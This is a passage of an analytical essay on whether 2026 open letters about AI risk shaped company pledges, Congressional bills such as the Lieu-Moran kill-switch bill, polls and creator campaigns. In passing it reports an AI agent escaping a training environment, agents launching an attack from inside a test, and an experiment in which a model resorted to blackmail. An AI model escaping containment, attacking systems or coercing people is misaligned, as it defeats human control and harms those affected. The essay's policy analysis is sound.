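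On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both went beyond the July statement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed both the red lines call and "Pacing the Frontier", had proposed the idea the week before. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

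Amodei (2026) was more specific about the law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls for legislation that requires risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and that sets speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he supports a slower pace but not the pause the letter asked for.

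The table shows which of these events have a known link to a letter.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Known link to a letter |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce their bill | None; it came before "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Early August | Congressman Josh Gottheimer calls for mandatory rules | Endorses "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace; Altman agrees within hours | Amodei links to "Pacing the Frontier" and the 2023 pause letter |
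| 21–22 September | 22 countries call for human control; Guterres calls for "responsible pacing" | Similar wording only |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House accord | None known |
| 4 October | Trump announces the "Super Intelligence Force" | None known |
| 9 November | Governments and companies sign the Paris Call | None known |
| 23 November | Guterres asks for a global framework within a year | None known |
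| 30 November | Altman and Brockman propose shared limits | News coverage mentions "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes principles for legislation | Keeps the phrase "pace the frontier" |

### What the companies did differently

Anthropic has since given outside evaluators employee-like access, the first step in Amodei's September plan. It also pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

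These changes are real, and a company that delays a model by six weeks gives up money, but accidents explain them better than letters do. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused because an agent had escaped from a training environment. Amodei offered evaluators access because he thought every company should behave as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

Staff opinion may have mattered too. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic now believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. The July statement could have helped such people find one another and speak up. Outsiders can't know whether it did without accounts from managers or staff of how they decided on the delays.

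### Congress has not acted

The Lieu and Moran bill goes furthest of the moderate proposals. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operators at least $500 million the year before. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day.

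Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill. It counts only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents began their attack inside a test and used an unreleased model, so the law might not have covered the event that inspired it. The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

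A rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules for overseeing frontier AI. It grew out of a June draft that predates both July letters. In September the Democrat Don Beyer led another bipartisan appeal for regulation, and Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026) reports that the lawmakers worried about cyberattacks and national security. On 23 October Zoë Baird was still asking Congress to set up a commission. Her article *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) described Congress and the president as far from consensus on what government should do.

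Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. They also quote the nearest thing to an official American reply, which came from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make small custom models can't.

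Some critics of the companies also dislike the voluntary approach. Dave Karpf, who had mocked the economists' statement, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that the industry should police itself, especially when the proposal came from the company that was winning.

### And the economists?

"We Must Act Now" has had even fewer known results. No law, government commission or public research fund is known to have come from it. The House Democrats held their listening session the day after the statement came out, too soon for it to have been the reason. Baird's proposed commission would deal with catastrophic risk, and she based her case on warnings from the industry. The committee of 1964 got at least a polite reply from the White House within about two weeks.

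The comparison is slightly unfair, because half of the economists' request was for research, which takes longer than five months and which they can begin without permission. Useful evidence of the statement's influence would be a grant programme that names it, or a company that cites it when starting to share employment data. Employees who wrote about losing control of AI could also point to an attack the week before, while the economists were warning of mass job displacement, which was still a forecast. If unemployment rises sharply, the signers will have a warning on record, and officials may return to it.

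### What the polls can show

Campaigners often cite polls to argue for a pause or ban. Team Human says that 68 per cent of voters back "a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence", citing a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group. Team Human's petition page doesn't give the question or the number of people asked. The figure also combines two policies, so it doesn't measure support for either one alone.

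The wording of the Future of Life Institute's two earlier American polls favoured its positions. In one, 64 per cent opposed superintelligence until it was provably safe, which was an easy choice because few people would want unsafe superintelligence. The other, for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, compared the sponsor's policies with a much less attractive package.

The polls suggest that most Americans would accept strict limits on AI, but they can't show that a letter persuaded anyone, because none repeats an identical question from before the letter appeared. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made readers rate AI as a little more capable of catastrophe, so letters plausibly move opinion slightly, though an attack by real AI agents probably moves it more.

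People can also support a policy without caring much about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. The research found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships. A politician who sees both results may conclude that a ban would be popular but that few people would base their vote on it.

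### From famous names to famous channels

This lack of public concern helps explain why campaigners turned to video creators. For a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on organisations and grants to persuade elite institutions that existential risk was serious. The letters were part of this strategy, since officials and journalists take famous scientists seriously. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded Palisade Research, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was now plenty of research on how AI can escape control but too few people to explain it to the public.

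Audience figures that the newspaper reported in April 2026 show the appeal of working with established creators. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Other campaigners ran an eight-week fellowship during which creators had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society.

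It is easier to buy views than to convince people. Green, who made the sponsored episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, had a video about an Anthropic experiment that attracted little interest until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. He took the word from a detail in Anthropic's paper, but a title like that can leave viewers with a poor idea of what the experiment found. Headlines about open letters can mislead readers too. MediaPost's *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) told advertisers that the July signers were urging the government to slow AI down, but the signers did not ask for that in their statement.

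The creators still draw on the elite lists for authority. Team Human tells visitors to its page that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked the government to make a slowdown possible, and it links to the Statement on Superintelligence. The creators supply the audience. Unlike a list of laureates or a popular video alone, the petition form turns some of that audience into constituents whose names a legislator can count.

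### Do more letters help?

Organisers have often defended letters as a way to create common knowledge, and events in the autumn of 2026 give that idea some support. After Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. They could respond that quickly partly because each already knew that the others, or their senior staff, took the danger seriously. The July signatures were one source of that knowledge. In 2023 a chief executive who called for restraint would have had to guess how rivals would react.

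But a warning can lose force when people hear it repeatedly and see nothing happen. After listing the November appeals, VandeHei and Allen wrote, "If all this sounds familiar, it should," and recounted similar ones from September. Reporters also begin to ask about the speakers instead of the danger. When executives issued warnings in September, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain.

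Signature counts do not show such fatigue. The Statement on Superintelligence has about four times as many signatures as the pause letter, though it is shorter and its organisers had more experience. Repetition probably does the most harm when a new letter only repeats the same fear from the same people. More than a thousand insiders signed "Pacing the Frontier" days after a serious accident, which gave journalists and politicians something new to discuss. Another statement from the same employees would have much less effect unless they promised to do something.

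More signatures also can't stop the race if each company would rather keep going while its rivals hold back, even if everyone knows that everyone is worried. A public declaration might be enough if each would gladly hold back once it was sure that the others would, but the companies' behaviour fits the first case. OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some work in the autumn, but they did so separately, and OpenAI complained about what it had lost. Both now want rules that would bind their competitors, which they would hardly need if they could rely on their competitors' public statements.
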